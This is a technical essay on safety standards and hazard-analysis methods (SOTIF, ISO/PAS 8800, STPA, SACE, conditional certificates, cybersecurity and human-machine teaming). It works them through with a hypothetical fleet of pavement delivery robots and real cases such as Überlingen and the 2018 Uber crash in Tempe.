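ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples below are for the robots' original perception model.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun on a street that runs west | A grey kerb in daylight |
| Unknown | A red kerb, before anyone at the company has thought of one | A kerb covered in chalk drawings, which the robot happens to detect |

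The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop and presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. In the paper's simplified account, engineers specify the function and analyse its risks. If a risk is too high, they look for the triggering conditions behind it. If the system's expected response to those conditions is unacceptable, they modify the function and update the specification. They then verify the system against the known hazardous scenarios and validate it by exploring for unknown ones. They add any hazardous scenarios they discover to the known ones, and if too much risk remains, they modify the function again.

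Unlike the 2019 version, the 2022 standard has a chapter on the period after release. It includes monitoring in the field and a process for resolving the problems found. In the red kerb example, this process might start when a robot stops with one wheel over the edge. An engineer looks at the images and suspects the colour, so the team tests other red kerbs and estimates how often the robots miss them. The scenario is now known and hazardous. It may become known and not hazardous after the team retrains the detector and tests it on red kerbs in rain, shade and darkness.

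Known scenarios can also become unknown again. After change (c), the new perception model, even a grey kerb in daylight is an unknown scenario until the company has repeated its tests.

### Twenty times more red kerbs

In ISO's account of how harm occurs, a triggering condition activates an insufficiency, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and harm follows if people are exposed and nobody gains control in time. With the severity of the harm held constant, this chain becomes a product:

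risk = rate of the triggering condition × P(hazardous behaviour, given the condition) × P(nobody averts harm, given the hazardous behaviour)

Suppose the city had always had a few red kerbs, beside fire hydrants, and the company knew about them. A robot had to stop at one about once every 1,000 hours. It failed to stop 1% of the time, and in 10% of those failures no helper, passer-by or driver prevented an accident. Then the city paints many more kerbs red, so robots have to stop at them 20 times as often. The last row assumes, as before, that the fleet runs for 3.65 million hours a year.

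| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stops needed at red kerbs, per robot-hour | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the robot fails to stop | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that nobody averts harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accidents per robot-hour | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| Accidents a year in the fleet | about 4 | 73 |

The risk has risen twentyfold although the machine is the same. Every bench test would give the same result as before, and so would a field statistic such as "failures per red kerb". To notice the increase, the company has to count how often its robots meet red kerbs. That count is a fact about the city, and many engineering teams would have no reason to collect it.

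Twenty is also a minimum if the other two probabilities get worse, for instance because the red kerbs overload the helpers.

ISO 21448 lists several types of remedy, and each acts on a different term of the product. A functional restriction, such as routing robots away from the painted streets, lowers the rate. A system modification, such as retraining the detector, lowers the probability that a robot fails to stop. To return to the old level of risk by retraining alone, the company would have to reduce that probability from 1% to 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000 red kerbs. It could instead hand authority to a helper before each red kerb, using a map to locate the kerbs because the robots' cameras are unreliable there. Helpers would then receive about 200 calls a day across the fleet, compared with 10 before the painting, which could be too many if each helper already looks after thirty robots.

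The calculation, like the formula for concrete and granite kerbs, works only for triggering conditions that somebody has identified.

### Additions for machine learning

ISO 21448 covers machine learning but contains relatively little guidance on how to build and check a learned component. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to provide this guidance. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448 because it includes systems that don't need to understand their surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

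The document provides a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements and design through verification to maintenance. For the kerb detector, engineers would analyse the training images for safety much as they analyse a circuit. They could discover at that stage that every kerb in the images is grey, but only if they checked colour.

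ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for a technology that has so many uses and changes so fast, so the document concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument. A company that follows it has a well-organised argument for its detector but no specified limit on the detector's error rate.

The 2025 paper *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this groundwork is missing for level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. In the red-kerb example, the company can use the product above to derive a target of one failure in 2,000 kerbs. To turn that into an error rate per image, it must also know how strongly errors in successive images are related.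 It cannot calculate such a product for a triggering condition that nobody has identified.

### Learning after release

ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on operation, with headings that include periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection, and "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the document also recommends deriving safety requirements from insufficiencies found in operation. For example, a near miss at a red kerb could lead to a new requirement for the detector and its training data. The requirements may also need adjusting during operation, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a system that estimates a battery's charge.

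*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes "continuous learning and adaptation" from real-world data in the life cycle. The phrase could mean that each vehicle learns as it drives, or that the maker collects data and periodically releases a retrained model. The sequence of retraining, validation, approval and deployment fits periodic releases much better, because the retrained model is validated and approved before it is used on the road.

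Ullrich and colleagues also favour regular offline learning and updates. They object to learning in the vehicle because each vehicle's safety would then depend on how its owner used it, whereas a fleet should behave consistently. If each of the 1,000 robots learned from its own streets, the company would soon have 1,000 different kerb detectors and no test results that applied to all of them. Central retraining avoids this, but every robot keeps the old weakness until the company has collected images and retrained, tested and released the model. In the meantime, the company has to rely on measures such as rerouting.

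ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), deals with the whole automated driving system rather than its AI components. It covers level 3 and level 4 automation; a level 4 vehicle needs no human fallback within its operational design domain. It provides for a layered safety case and for assumptions about matters outside the driving system, such as user training and instructions for emergency crews. For the period after release, it covers field monitoring, change management, maintenance, and crash handling. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a manufacturer that retrains a perception model would have to consider both the annex and the guidance on change management.

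ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems and related elements that were in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025. This boundary is hard to apply to a product that changes constantly. For example, a fleet launched in 2024 is exempt, but a perception model that its engineers began developing in 2026 arguably isn't. The guidance is also changing, as ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

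### The state of SOTIF research

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reviews research on SOTIF for automated driving. It follows PRISMA, a widely used set of guidelines for systematic reviews. A search of six databases and some external sources produced 1,014 results. Removing duplicates and applying basic criteria such as language and date left 550. Screening titles and abstracts and checking access to the full texts left 204. The reviewers then assessed whether each publication had passed peer review, was useful for research or practice, and gave enough information about SOTIF, which left 96. They dropped 44 more as redundant or of limited value and report a final set of 51, although 96 minus 44 is 52. The papers date from 2018 to 2023.

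The review associates successful SOTIF work with risk assessment and mitigation, system design, and testing and validation. These categories are too broad to give an engineering team much help in deciding what to do first. The review is more useful on the difficulties, which it lists as unknown scenarios, human factors, sensor limitations and system complexity. It also finds that research has paid too little attention to how people interact with automated vehicles and lacks unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures.

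Many of the methods had also been tested only narrowly. Patel and colleagues mention a study of fog that did not extend to other weather, a validation method based on a simplified lane-keeping system, and a monitoring framework that nobody had tried in real traffic. Several studies relied on accident data from Germany, which may not represent other countries. The review did not estimate how far any method reduces accidents, and its search terms were limited to automated driving, so it is weak evidence about pavement robots. Without common criteria, two robot operators could both report that they had completed a SOTIF analysis, and a city would have no agreed way to compare their analyses.

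### Showing that unknown hazards are rare

Because unknown hazardous scenarios cannot be counted, ISO's approach uses an acceptance criterion and a validation target to show that few remain. A maker first sets the acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. It then sets a validation target that would support the criterion with enough confidence, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

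If the test drives are a fair sample of real use, they include unknown scenarios in proportion to how often these occur, so they measure the total risk without requiring a list. The total also matters more to the public than the number of unknown scenarios, because one that arises every day is worse than a thousand that each arise once a century.

Statisticians can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose the company has classified 400 near misses by triggering condition, and 12 conditions have appeared only once. The chance that the next near miss has a new triggering condition is then about 12/400, or 3%. The estimate depends on engineers classifying the conditions correctly and on the mix of conditions staying the same.

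Deliberately searching for dangerous scenarios is faster than waiting for them to occur. Patel and colleagues describe a 2024 framework that uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to find rare but dangerous driving scenarios. Such a search can uncover many previously unknown hazards, but it doesn't sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, so it can't by itself show how much risk remains.

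Burton and McDermid doubt that the standard's approach is enough. They point out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting quantitative criteria for whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. They also argue that complex systems will inevitably retain some, especially conditions that combine the environment and the system's own state in complicated ways. Any argument that these conditions are rare is itself subject to considerable assurance uncertainty. The system and its surroundings also change, so past data are an unreliable guide to future risk.

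The lack of a numerical target is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a regulator can choose one. Burton and McDermid mention a target in EU rules of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. For the robot fleet, that would be about one event every three years, and demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take roughly eight years without an event. Unknown hazards are inevitable, but they don't defeat the approach, because it aims for acceptable risk rather than zero risk.

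The more serious objection is that the test drives sampled the city as it was at the time, and the city can change. Driving past grey kerbs, for any number of miles, does not test how the robots handle red ones.

Burton and McDermid therefore want systems to be resilient, meaning able to handle events that nobody foresaw, and want operators to keep looking for new triggering conditions throughout a system's life. One resilient design would make a robot stop whenever its map shows a kerb within two metres and its camera doesn't. The robot would stop at kerbs hidden by red paint, snow or fallen leaves, even if no engineer had listed those conditions. The design requires an accurate map, however, and the company may not find out when a city moves a kerb.

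## Hazards from interactions: other systems, attackers and the operating organisation

Machines can cause an accident together even if none of them breaks and each meets its own specification. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which sent the computer a false signal that the craft had touched down. The computer switched off the thrusters, as it should have done on the ground, and the lander crashed.

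Change (f), the arrival of another firm's robots, can produce a slower accident of the same kind. Suppose roadworks have narrowed a crossing over a 7-metre road to the width of one robot. A robot from each firm sets off from opposite kerbs while the crossing is empty, and they meet in the middle. Both robots stop for obstacles and wait for them to move, so both are stuck in the traffic lane, even though their brakes work and their cameras have detected everything correctly. Either firm could call this an insufficiency of specification, but tests with pedestrians would not have revealed it, because pedestrians step aside. Reversing may not help either, because if both robots back off, wait ten seconds and try again, they will meet again.

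### Tracing an accident back to a command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before they cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contains practical instructions. The method treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for commands from a program, person or organisation that would be dangerous in some circumstances. According to Thomas (2020), it can help them anticipate causes including confused operators, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

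Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a road user, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the hazard is a robot standing in a traffic lane. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes it as a hierarchy of commands and feedback, with more authority nearer the top. For the fleet, the city council is at the top, followed by the company's managers, the remote helpers, each robot's controller, and the motors and brakes. The other firm has a similar column. No arrow connects the two columns below the council, so the robots, helpers and managers at one firm cannot tell those at the other what they are about to do.

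The third step is to identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. At the crossing, for example, it is unsafe for the robot's controller to command "enter" while another robot is about to enter from the opposite side.

Finally, analysts work out why a controller might do this. A controller acts on its process model, its internal picture of the situation, which may be wrong. A parked van could hide the other robot, or the software could classify that robot as a litter bin. The picture could also be right but the rule for using it wrong. For example, the controller might register a robot opposite and predict that it will give way, as most pedestrians do. A helper, whose map shows only the company's own robots, could also order the robot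 to go.

Each scenario suggests a requirement, which analysts have to put through the same steps. If both firms adopted the rule "do not enter while another robot is waiting opposite", the road would stay clear, but two robots arriving together would wait indefinitely on the dropped kerbs. A wheelchair user might then have to go into the road further along. The firms need to agree on a rule about which robot goes first.

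STPA can also cover decisions that an engineering file often omits. Analysts can examine a manager's command to "give each helper thirty robots" in the same way as a command to brake. However, the method has no built-in way to tell when the list of scenarios is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This structure can reveal a skipped combination of controller and command. It is much less likely to reveal a controller missing from the diagram, such as one at the second firm if the diagram was drawn before that firm arrived.

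### What the robot decides, and in what surroundings

STPA does not prescribe how to describe an operating environment such as a street. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers this in more detail. It sets out eight stages, from the operating context to verification, that produce a safety case.

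Engineers start with an operational domain model, SACE's broader term for what carmakers call the operational design domain. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing only "doors" in a model of an office is too coarse for a robot with laser sensors, which may not detect a translucent door. Similarly, a model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children. The delivery company's model would need to separate "obstacle" into people, who usually step aside, and robots, which may not. SACE also requires engineers to consider "non-mission interactions", meaning encounters with things that have no role in the task, such as a competitor's robot.

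The next stage concerns decisions. Engineers break a scenario into steps, find the points at which the system must choose, and combine the true state of the world with the system's belief about it and the available options. For the narrow crossing, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Is another robot about to enter? | The robot's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Enter | Both robots stuck in the traffic lane |
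| Yes | Yes | Wait on the dropped kerb | Possible obstruction of the pavement |
| Yes | No | Enter | Both robots stuck in the traffic lane |
| No | Yes | Wait on the dropped kerb | Needless delay and possible obstruction |
| No | No | Enter | Safe |

SACE defines a hazardous scenario by the situation and the decision. It leaves out the belief because a wrong belief is only one possible cause. The first and third rows therefore describe the same hazardous scenario. A better camera would help with the third row but not the first, where the robot has detected the other robot and proceeds anyway.

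Engineers then write a safe operating concept. It contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", requirements for the whole system and, if necessary, a reduced operating domain with the conditions under which it applies. For example, the company could require its robots to wait two metres back from the dropped kerb when another robot is opposite, and keep them off crossings narrower than 1.5 metres on streets that the other firm serves.

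Hawkins and colleagues limit the SACE guidance to individual systems and to work done before deployment. It covers encounters with other autonomous systems but does not explicitly address the extra problems that arise when several systems collaborate. The company can treat the other firm's robots as part of the surroundings, but the other firm may change their behaviour with an overnight update. In SACE's stage for operation outside the defined domain, engineers show that the system recognises the domain's boundary and has a strategy to minimise risk beyond it. A robot may be able to recognise snow, but it would have much more trouble recognising that a familiar-looking robot no longer gives way.

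### Extending the vehicle standards to behaviour

Carmakers face a related problem because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were not written to cover everything about how a vehicle should behave in traffic. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) adds "behavioural safety", which concerns how engineers program a vehicle to behave, such as when deciding who goes first at a crossing. It groups this with functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) under the name "operational safety".

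Erz's doctoral dissertation, *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2026), proposes a life cycle for operational safety that extends both standards. It adds a phase in which engineers, before specifying the technical system, define where and how the vehicle will operate, analyse the hazards of that domain and write an operational safety concept that takes account of the law. It also organises the work in repeated cycles that continue through operation and maintenance until the vehicle is withdrawn.

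Under this proposal, the safety file would include a separate hazard analysis of behaviour. The only evidence so far is a case study of a simulated motorway pilot that drives without human fallback. Erz leaves platooning (vehicles travelling in a coordinated group) and the derivation of numerical risk criteria to future research. The proposal could help one firm decide how its robots should behave at the crossing, but it doesn't yet show how two firms could agree on that behaviour.

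### Safety certificates with conditions

Systems that are safe on their own often form an unsafe combination. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, explain that safety is a property of the whole system in its context, and that no single participant can see this whole. They recommend that one participant organise each cooperation and take responsibility for its safety while it lasts.

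Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. If five firms each have ten software versions on the streets, there are 1,000 possible pairings of robots from different firms, but when two robots meet, only their own pairing matters. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, make the more general point that many variables that are open during development have known values during operation, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

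*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which experts issue during development after checking the safety argument by hand. Each certificate lists the guarantees a system can give and the demands that other systems must meet first. It can also require run-time evidence, which is a yes-or-no check on the current situation. The systems carry the certificates in machine-readable form and compare them when they connect.

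Their example is a baler that steers the tractor pulling it. Products on the market at the time worked only for pairs of tractor and baler that the manufacturers had analysed together. With conditional certificates, the baler could work with any tractor that guaranteed, with enough integrity, not to accelerate by itself from standstill. It would require a higher integrity level near houses than in an empty field. If the tractor could meet neither level, the baler would fall back on a default guarantee that it can always give, with very limited functions.

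The company's robot (A) could have three guarantees at the narrow crossing, ordered from best to worst. It crosses the 7-metre road in five seconds at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second.

| Guarantee | What robot A does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosses while robot B waits | B guarantees to stay off the crossing for 15 seconds after agreeing; the radio link works; A detects nothing on the crossing |
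| 2 | Crosses without an agreement | A detects nothing on the crossing and no other robot within 20 metres of the far side |
| 3 (default) | Waits two metres back from the dropped kerb or takes another route | None |

A guarantee is available only if all its conditions are true, so the calculation is simple enough to run on any robot. The second guarantee uses 20 metres because the other robot, at 7 mph, covers about 16 metres in five seconds.

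If no guarantee matches, robot A uses its default and waits on the pavement. This may happen because robot B's software predates the scheme, or because B may guarantee to wait for only three seconds. If B also waits on the pavement, the road stays clear and safe, but somebody still has to decide which robot moves. If each of the company's 1,000 robots had one such encounter a day and called a helper, the helpers would receive 1,000 extra calls a day, which might be more than the control room could handle.

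The default of stopping is also safe only while A is on the pavement. If the radio fails when A is halfway across, stopping is the worst thing it can do. A and B must therefore complete the agreement before A starts to cross, and B's promise must hold without further messages. This is why B must promise 15 seconds for a five-second crossing.

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues state that the scheme also requires each industry to standardise the safety properties used in guarantees and demands, and the protocol for comparing them. Competing delivery firms would have to agree on what "stay off the crossing" means, and on which robot takes charge when two robots make that demand at once. The firm whose robot takes charge could be held responsible for an encounter it only partly controls, and that responsibility may be harder to settle than the protocol.

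*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that guarantees alone are not enough to establish assurance during operation, because the argument behind them matters too. A "yes" from the certificate means that the listed conditions hold, but not that they are still the right conditions. If the city widens the road to 30 metres, A needs more than 20 seconds to cross and the 15-second promise becomes dangerous, although every check still passes. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) propose reassembling the safety case itself after each reconfiguration, using a smart factory as the example. In the road case, this would help only if the argument included the road's width.

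### When the source of change is an adversary

A certificate is useful only if the information robot B sends is true. An attacker with a cheap radio could impersonate B, promise to wait and then send a real robot into the crossing. Safety engineers usually treat faults and triggering conditions as events with a frequency, but this approach fits attacks poorly because an attacker chooses when to act and learns from failed attempts.

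Deliberate attacks undermine some of the probability calculations behind safety arguments. If two sensors each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will be out of action in about one hour in a million. That independence gives no protection against an attacker who can disable both. Similarly, if all 1,000 robots in a fleet accept the same key, its theft would expose them all at once.

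ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, addresses this with a threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what an attacker might want to compromise, such as the helper's stop command, and the damage that could follow. They trace the attack paths and rate how feasible each one is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. They combine this rating with the severity of the damage, which may be injury, financial loss or loss of privacy, and decide how to treat the risk. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for new vulnerabilities. A path's feasibility rating can rise within a year, for example if an attack that needed an expert comes to need only a downloaded program.

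Defences also change how attackers behave. If the firms add digital signatures to make robots hard to impersonate, an attacker could jam the radio instead. Every robot that needs an agreement would then use its default guarantee and wait, so a jammer near a busy junction could fill the pavement with stationary robots. The default guarantee is designed to protect against missing information, but an attacker can trigger it deliberately by blocking that information. The engineers need to include the default guarantee in the threat analysis, and perhaps make robots leave the area after a few minutes.

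Some attacks don't involve computers. HORIBA MIRA's (2023) safety and security framework for low-speed automated vehicles lists assault on board as a hazard to passengers, alongside hard braking. A teenager with a roll of red tape could create a false kerb in the middle of the pavement. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of electrical and electronic systems, so the safety and security teams could each reasonably think the other was responsible for dealing with the tape.

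### A security patch that lengthens the stop

A security patch is like any other update, except that it is often urgent. Suppose researchers discover that anyone nearby can forge commands to the robots. The company's patch makes each robot check a signature before obeying a helper, and the check takes 0.15 seconds on the robots' old processors.

A robot travelling at 7 mph on new brake pads needs about 1.6 metres to stop. If it has to stop within 2 metres of the point where a helper sends the command, it can travel only about 0.4 metres during any delays. With a security patch that causes a 0.15-second delay, the robot travels almost 0.5 metres before braking, which brings the total to 2.1 metres and breaks the safety requirement. A security test would show that the patch had closed a security hole, but would not detect this failure.

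The company could delay the patch and look for a faster method, but the robots would remain open to attack in the meantime. It could also release the patch at once with a lower speed limit. Stopping distance including the delay is

d = v²/2a + vt

where v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the delay. With d at 2 metres, a at 3 m/s² and t at 0.15 seconds, the highest permissible speed is about 6.8 mph. For worn pads that decelerate at only 2 m/s², the limit falls from 6.3 to 5.7 mph. The loss of speed is small, but the company can find this solution only if its security team knows that the stopping distance depends on the delay.

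Engineers can make such dependencies visible by writing them as contracts between components, for instance "the radio module passes on a stop command within 0.1 seconds". Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes a project that linked safety requirements to component guarantees in this way and used monitors to detect deviations during operation. The researchers evaluated their concepts in simulated and real vehicles. Such a contract would have exposed the slow signature check during bench testing, if somebody had thought to include the delay.

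### The company as part of the system

People can also disrupt coordination between machines. In July 2002 two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in Germany. Their collision-avoidance units had coordinated so that one aircraft would climb and the other would descend. The air traffic controller did not know this and told the first crew to descend, which they did. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Similarly, a helper who sees a robot waiting at an apparently empty crossing might send it forward, unaware that it has just coordinated with another machine to stay where it is. The helper's screen needs to show what the machines have coordinated.

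*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) includes Überlingen among its case studies and divides the management of safety into three layers, which are governance, the management of individual systems, and the task and technical layer. The narrow crossing involves all three. The city licensed two firms separately, each firm planned its routes without the other's, and the robots met in the road. The cheapest remedy may be at the governance layer, where the city could make narrow crossings one-way for robots. That would need no radio, certificates or new software standard, but it would need enough crossings for robots to have a way back.

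A safety case therefore also has to cover the operating company's organisation. For trials of automated vehicles in Britain, BSI's *PAS 1881:2026 Assuring the Operational Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets requirements for an operational safety case and the safety management system that supports it.

### Resilience without a pass mark

Burton and McDermid, like SACE, call for systems that are resilient to unforeseen events. Resilience engineering applies the same aim to the whole system, including its staff and managers. For the delivery company, this might mean measures that don't depend on predicting what will go wrong, such as keeping one helper free for surprises, letting any helper halt the fleet without asking a manager, and having a direct telephone line to the other firm's control room.

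Critics object that resilience has no pass or fail criterion. A city official can check a measured stopping distance against a 2-metre limit, but has no such limit for "copes well with surprises". A company could also use its supposed resilience to excuse a superficial hazard analysis.

Unannounced exercises provide a partial answer. An outsider could choose a disturbance, such as cutting the link to 200 robots at five in the afternoon, and the company would pass if every robot was off the road within a minute. If the company passed 20 exercises drawn at random from a large collection, the official could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 14% of the disturbances in that collection. This is a weak criterion, and it covers only the kinds of disturbance that the outsider thought of.

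The objection is strong against treating "the company is resilient" as sufficient grounds for a permit. It is much weaker against the individual provisions, because an inspector can check them, for example by counting how many helpers are free at five in the afternoon or by calling the other firm's control room to see whether anyone answers.

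## Human-machine teaming: people as safeguard, partner and source of hazard

In human-machine teaming, people and an automated system share a task and depend on each other's actions. Safety cases often rely on the people to catch the machine's errors, but whether they can do so depends on their role.

A supervisor watches the machine continuously and corrects it without waiting for a request. A driver ready to take over can do something else until the machine issues a warning. A remote helper responds to requests from many machines. A teammate does part of the task while the machine does the rest.

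| Role | Safety goal | What the person must know | What the person must notice | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervisor | Correct the machine's errors before they cause harm | The machine's limits and what it should be doing now | The error itself, often without an alarm | Often a few seconds |
| Driver ready to take over | Resume driving safely when the machine reaches a limit | The traffic situation at the moment of handover | The warning | The warning period in the design |
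| Remote helper | Resolve what the machine can't, without creating a new danger | Local rules and what the cameras don't show | The call, and any error in the machine's picture of the scene | As long as the machine can safely wait |
| Teammate | Keep the combined actions safe | Who is doing what at this moment | A change in the machine's plan | Until the two sets of actions conflict |

One person can have several of these roles. The delivery company's helpers mostly answer calls. But if a fault keeps a robot's motor pushing after a command to stop, the robot may not call anyone, and a helper then has to act as a supervisor and spot it among thirty others. A safety case that relies on "a remote helper" needs to specify which job the helper is doing, because a control room can work well for one and badly for the other.

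### The supervisor in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, reconstructs the final seconds from the car's logs, a camera facing the operator and phone records.

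| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead, but the software never classifies her correctly |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian comes within an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
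| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. This estimate is probably too low, because it appears to subtract the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so the last chance to brake came about a second later than the estimate implies.

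The operator therefore had enough time but was not watching. A television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout, and the operator looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. NTSB attributes the distraction to automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system. It cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when the system rarely failed.

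Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. This suggests that streaming television at the wheel reflected a problem with the job as well as misconduct by one employee.

Uber's design also depended heavily on the operator. The software suppressed braking to prevent a false alarm from causing a violent stop and to let the operator take control. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking as well. In simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

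Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash. The remaining operator had to watch the road, keep both hands ready above the wheel and record unusual events on a tablet. As in change (e), a staffing decision weakened a protection without altering the machine. Uber had no formal safety plan in which to check what depended on the second operator.

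### Controllability when control is shared

Carmakers count human intervention as a safeguard through controllability, the part of the ISO 26262 rating that reflects how many people would avoid the harm. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) traces the automotive version of this concept to European research projects of the early 1990s and identifies three assumptions behind it: the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it; the driver is part of the control loop and so remains aware of the road; and a system that detects its own failure can safely switch itself off.

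These assumptions suit an engine controller. In one of Monkhouse's examples, engineers allow a fault to accelerate the car by up to 1.5 m/s² more than the driver demands, for at most one second. A driver who is already using the accelerator will notice the surge and lift off or brake.

Lane-keeping assistance corrects the steering when a car drifts, which may happen because the driver has stopped paying attention. If the system fails and switches itself off while the driver is inattentive, the driver has to take over the steering unprepared. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) note in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* that automation may also affect how well drivers identify hazards, react and re-engage with driving.

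Suppose attentive drivers avoid harm in 95% of failures and inattentive ones in 20%. If drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, they avoid harm in about 91% of failures, which counts as normally controllable. If they are inattentive a third of the time, the figure falls to 70%, and the same failure is rated difficult to control. Since people tend to watch a reliable system less closely, an update that makes failures rarer can worsen the controllability rating of those that remain.

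An experiment on takeover times can miss this effect if the participants know that a takeover is coming. The average time is also a poor guide to safety. If drivers have only two to four seconds to take over, as in Tempe, engineers need to know what share of them would take longer, including drivers who have used the system for weeks without a failure.

Monkhouse proposes a version of STPA, the hazard analysis built around unsafe commands, for vehicles whose control is shared between driver and automation. Analysts first list the driving skills that the automation provides and those the driver must still provide. They then use this division to look for unsafe commands and for accidents that sharing control could cause. Monkhouse applied the method to several levels of automation and calls the result a proof of concept. A team from the autonomous-vehicle company Oxbotica analysed the highest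 level. The method identifies causes, but engineers still have to measure how often drivers are inattentive.

### Two controllers and one brake

Ordinary STPA examines each controller's commands separately, but in Tempe the danger arose because the software left emergency braking to an operator who was relying on it to drive. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to such combinations.

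They define nine features of collaborative control. Controllers may coordinate with each other, complete a control loop together, align their understanding of the situation, and share or transfer authority over a command. The division of authority, the hierarchy, the team's membership and the connections between members may also change during operation.

Analysts then look for circumstances in which a combination of commands would be unsafe. If both a robot's controller and a remote helper can apply the brake, there are four combinations:

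| Robot's controller | Helper | Example of unsafe circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | Does not brake | A child runs out, and each leaves the braking to the other |
| Brakes | Does not brake | The robot stops for a plastic bag while the helper is trying to clear it from a crossing |
| Does not brake | Brakes | The helper reacts to delayed video and stops a robot that was about to leave the road |
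| Brakes | Brakes | Both stop the robot on a crossing, and each waits for the other to release it |

Two controllers with two commands each produce 16 combinations, and three controllers with three commands each produce 512. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to keep the number of combinations manageable. They also consider the order of commands. For example, a helper could end remote control before the robot's own controller has resumed, leaving the robot briefly uncontrolled.

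Finally, analysts ask how each unsafe combination could arise. In one example from the presentation, a fleet controller revises its plan so often that the human operator is always reviewing a new version and approves one too late.

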